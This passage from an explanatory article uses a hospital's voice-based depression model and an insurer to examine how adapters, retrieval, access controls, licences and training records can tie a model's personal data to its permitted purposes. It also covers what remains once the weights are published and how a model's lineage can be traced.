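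Modules can also separate purposes. Shi and colleagues suggest that an operator could use a module trained on toxic text in research and switch it off in a product for the general public. A company could give each employee only the modules that match their access rights. This works as long as the operator controls which modules are active.

Another approach, gradient routing, is meant to separate knowledge within a single training run. The developer labels some of the data, and the training program lets those examples change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later delete. This works better for removing a subject such as virology than for removing information about a particular person, because the developer has to decide before training what it might want to remove. The rest of the model can still learn the same things from related text that nobody labelled.

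### Keeping data outside the weights

Many systems don't need to learn personal data. A clinic's chatbot, for example, can use retrieval to look up a patient's chart when a doctor asks about her. Deleting the chart keeps it out of later answers, as long as the clinic also clears its backups, logs and saved answers and has never trained the model on the charts. Google offers protected storage to consumers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a persistent memory layer meant to protect a user's data across devices.

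Retrieval can also tie information to a purpose, because access to the database can depend on who is asking and why. A hospital could let doctors search psychiatric records and deny the billing department the same search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with filtering. A provider would leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a database, and open the database only to trusted users. They did not build such a system, but their filtered models could use passages supplied to them, which suggests that it could work.

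Looking things up is less useful for the depression model, which has to learn a pattern from many voices that no single recording contains. The hospital could compare each new voice with the most similar stored recordings, so that deleting a recording would remove its influence completely. But it would have to keep the recordings for as long as it used the system, and any clinic running its own copy would need them too.

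An adapter suits the hospital better. This is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. In a common version, each adapted layer calculates

output = W · x + B · (A · x)

where W holds the original weights and A and B are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B, the adapter adds about 131,000, less than 1% of that.

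The hospital could start from a public speech model and train only a single adapter on its patients' recordings, leaving the model itself unchanged. Deleting the adapter would restore the public model exactly. To remove one patient, the hospital would retrain the adapter on the other 1,999 recordings, which is far quicker than training a speech model from scratch. A software company could likewise keep a separate adapter for each client, so that one client's emails never influence the answers another client gets.

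The hospital could also keep one adapter for diagnosing depression and another for transcribing consultations, each trained on data collected for that purpose. Someone who receives only the transcription adapter can't use it to diagnose depression. But this separation is easily lost, because adding the product of B and A to W merges the adapter into the model as a single file. The developer can then undo the merge only with a copy of the original weights or of the adapter.

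### Controlling who uses the model

The hospital can control its model's use most directly by keeping the model file on its own server and giving others hosted access. It could refuse the insurer an account or close one that a clinic misused. It could also restrict the output, for instance by returning a result only when a doctor has linked the recording to a patient's chart. The output filters that the EDPB recommends to prevent leaks work at the same point in the system.

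These controls are the only technical measures here that would protect applicants who were never patients. They don't reduce the model's accuracy, but the hospital has to run a server for other clinics and check its users. It also can't see what happens to the results. A clinic with a valid account could submit an insurer's recordings and pass on the diagnoses, and the hospital might notice only a sudden increase in the clinic's requests.

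A licence still applies after the developer hands over the model file. The hospital could sell its model on the condition that the buyer uses it only to treat patients. Developers that publish their weights sometimes impose conditions too. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but someone has to discover the breach and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. Patients and applicants usually can't sue because they are not parties to the licence.

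### After the weights are published

O'Brien and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that nobody can recall all existing copies of a model once the public can download it. Whoever has the file can run it without the developer's filters, fine-tune it and pass it on. The table shows what each design does while the hospital keeps its model on its own server, and how much of that remains once the insurer has a copy of the model, including any modules or adapters.

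| Design | On the hospital's server | Once the insurer has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a recording out | Keeps that patient's influence out of the model | Still works |
| Differential privacy | Limits each patient's influence | Still works |
| Module or adapter | Lets the hospital remove patients' influence | The insurer can keep using it |
| Retrieval | Lets the hospital delete records | Still works if the hospital kept the database |
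| Access controls and output filters | Let the hospital refuse a use | The insurer can ignore them |
| Licence | Sets conditions for users | The hospital can sue if it learns of a breach |

Only the measures that the hospital takes before or during training are built into the weights, and neither restricts what the model is used for. A developer that wants to honour later erasure requests, or to hold users to one purpose, therefore has a strong reason not to publish the weights. It could instead publish a general model and keep the sensitive adapter and database on its own server.

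After a model is published, an authority can still ban the insurer from processing applicants' data with it. But the authority has to find each user separately, and the developer often can't help because it doesn't know who downloaded the model.

### Tracing a purpose from one model to the next

An authority investigating the insurer would need to know where its model came from. The EDPB expects developers to keep records of their training sources, the measures applied to each, the tests they ran and the documents they gave to later users. Those records are meant to show whether a model is anonymous. To trace a purpose, the authority would also need records of what people were told when the data was collected, and a link from each model to the one before it.

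| Step | Example | Records an authority would need |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hospital records 2,000 patients | The consent form, the stated purpose and any later withdrawals |
| Fine-tuning | The hospital adapts a company's speech model | Which model it started from, which recordings it used and which it left out |
| Transfer | The insurer obtains a copy | The recipient, the date, the permitted uses and the exact version |
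| Further fine-tuning | The insurer trains the model on its own calls | The model it started from, the new data and what callers were told |
| Distillation | The insurer trains a smaller model to imitate the first | Which model supplied the answers, and the recordings sent to it |

If the legal proposal to limit models to the purposes of their training data became law, an authority could use these records to work out what each new model may do:

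permitted uses of the new model = permitted uses of the old model ∩ permitted uses of the new data

The symbol ∩ stands for the uses on both lists. The hospital's patients agreed to psychiatric diagnosis, and the insurer's callers expected it to handle their calls. No use is on both lists, so the insurer could not lawfully train a model on the hospital's legal basis.

To identify each version of a model, a developer can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one weight changes. If the insurer's file has the same hash as the hospital's, it is almost certainly the same model. A different hash doesn't rule out that one model was derived from the other, because a single step of fine-tuning changes the hash. Showing that link requires the training records, and an authority can check a sample of them by repeating some of the training steps.

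Distillation is harder to trace because the new model can start from random weights and learn only from the old model's answers. The finished model may reveal little about whether this happened. In a recent dispute, Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder notes that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking requests and those answers would be missing from the training data. But a model could also have this weakness because its developer never taught it to hack.

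Records kept by the older model's operator would be better evidence. If the insurer had sent its recordings to the hospital's server, the hospital's log would contain thousands of requests from one account. If the insurer had run its own copy of the model, only the insurer would have a log.
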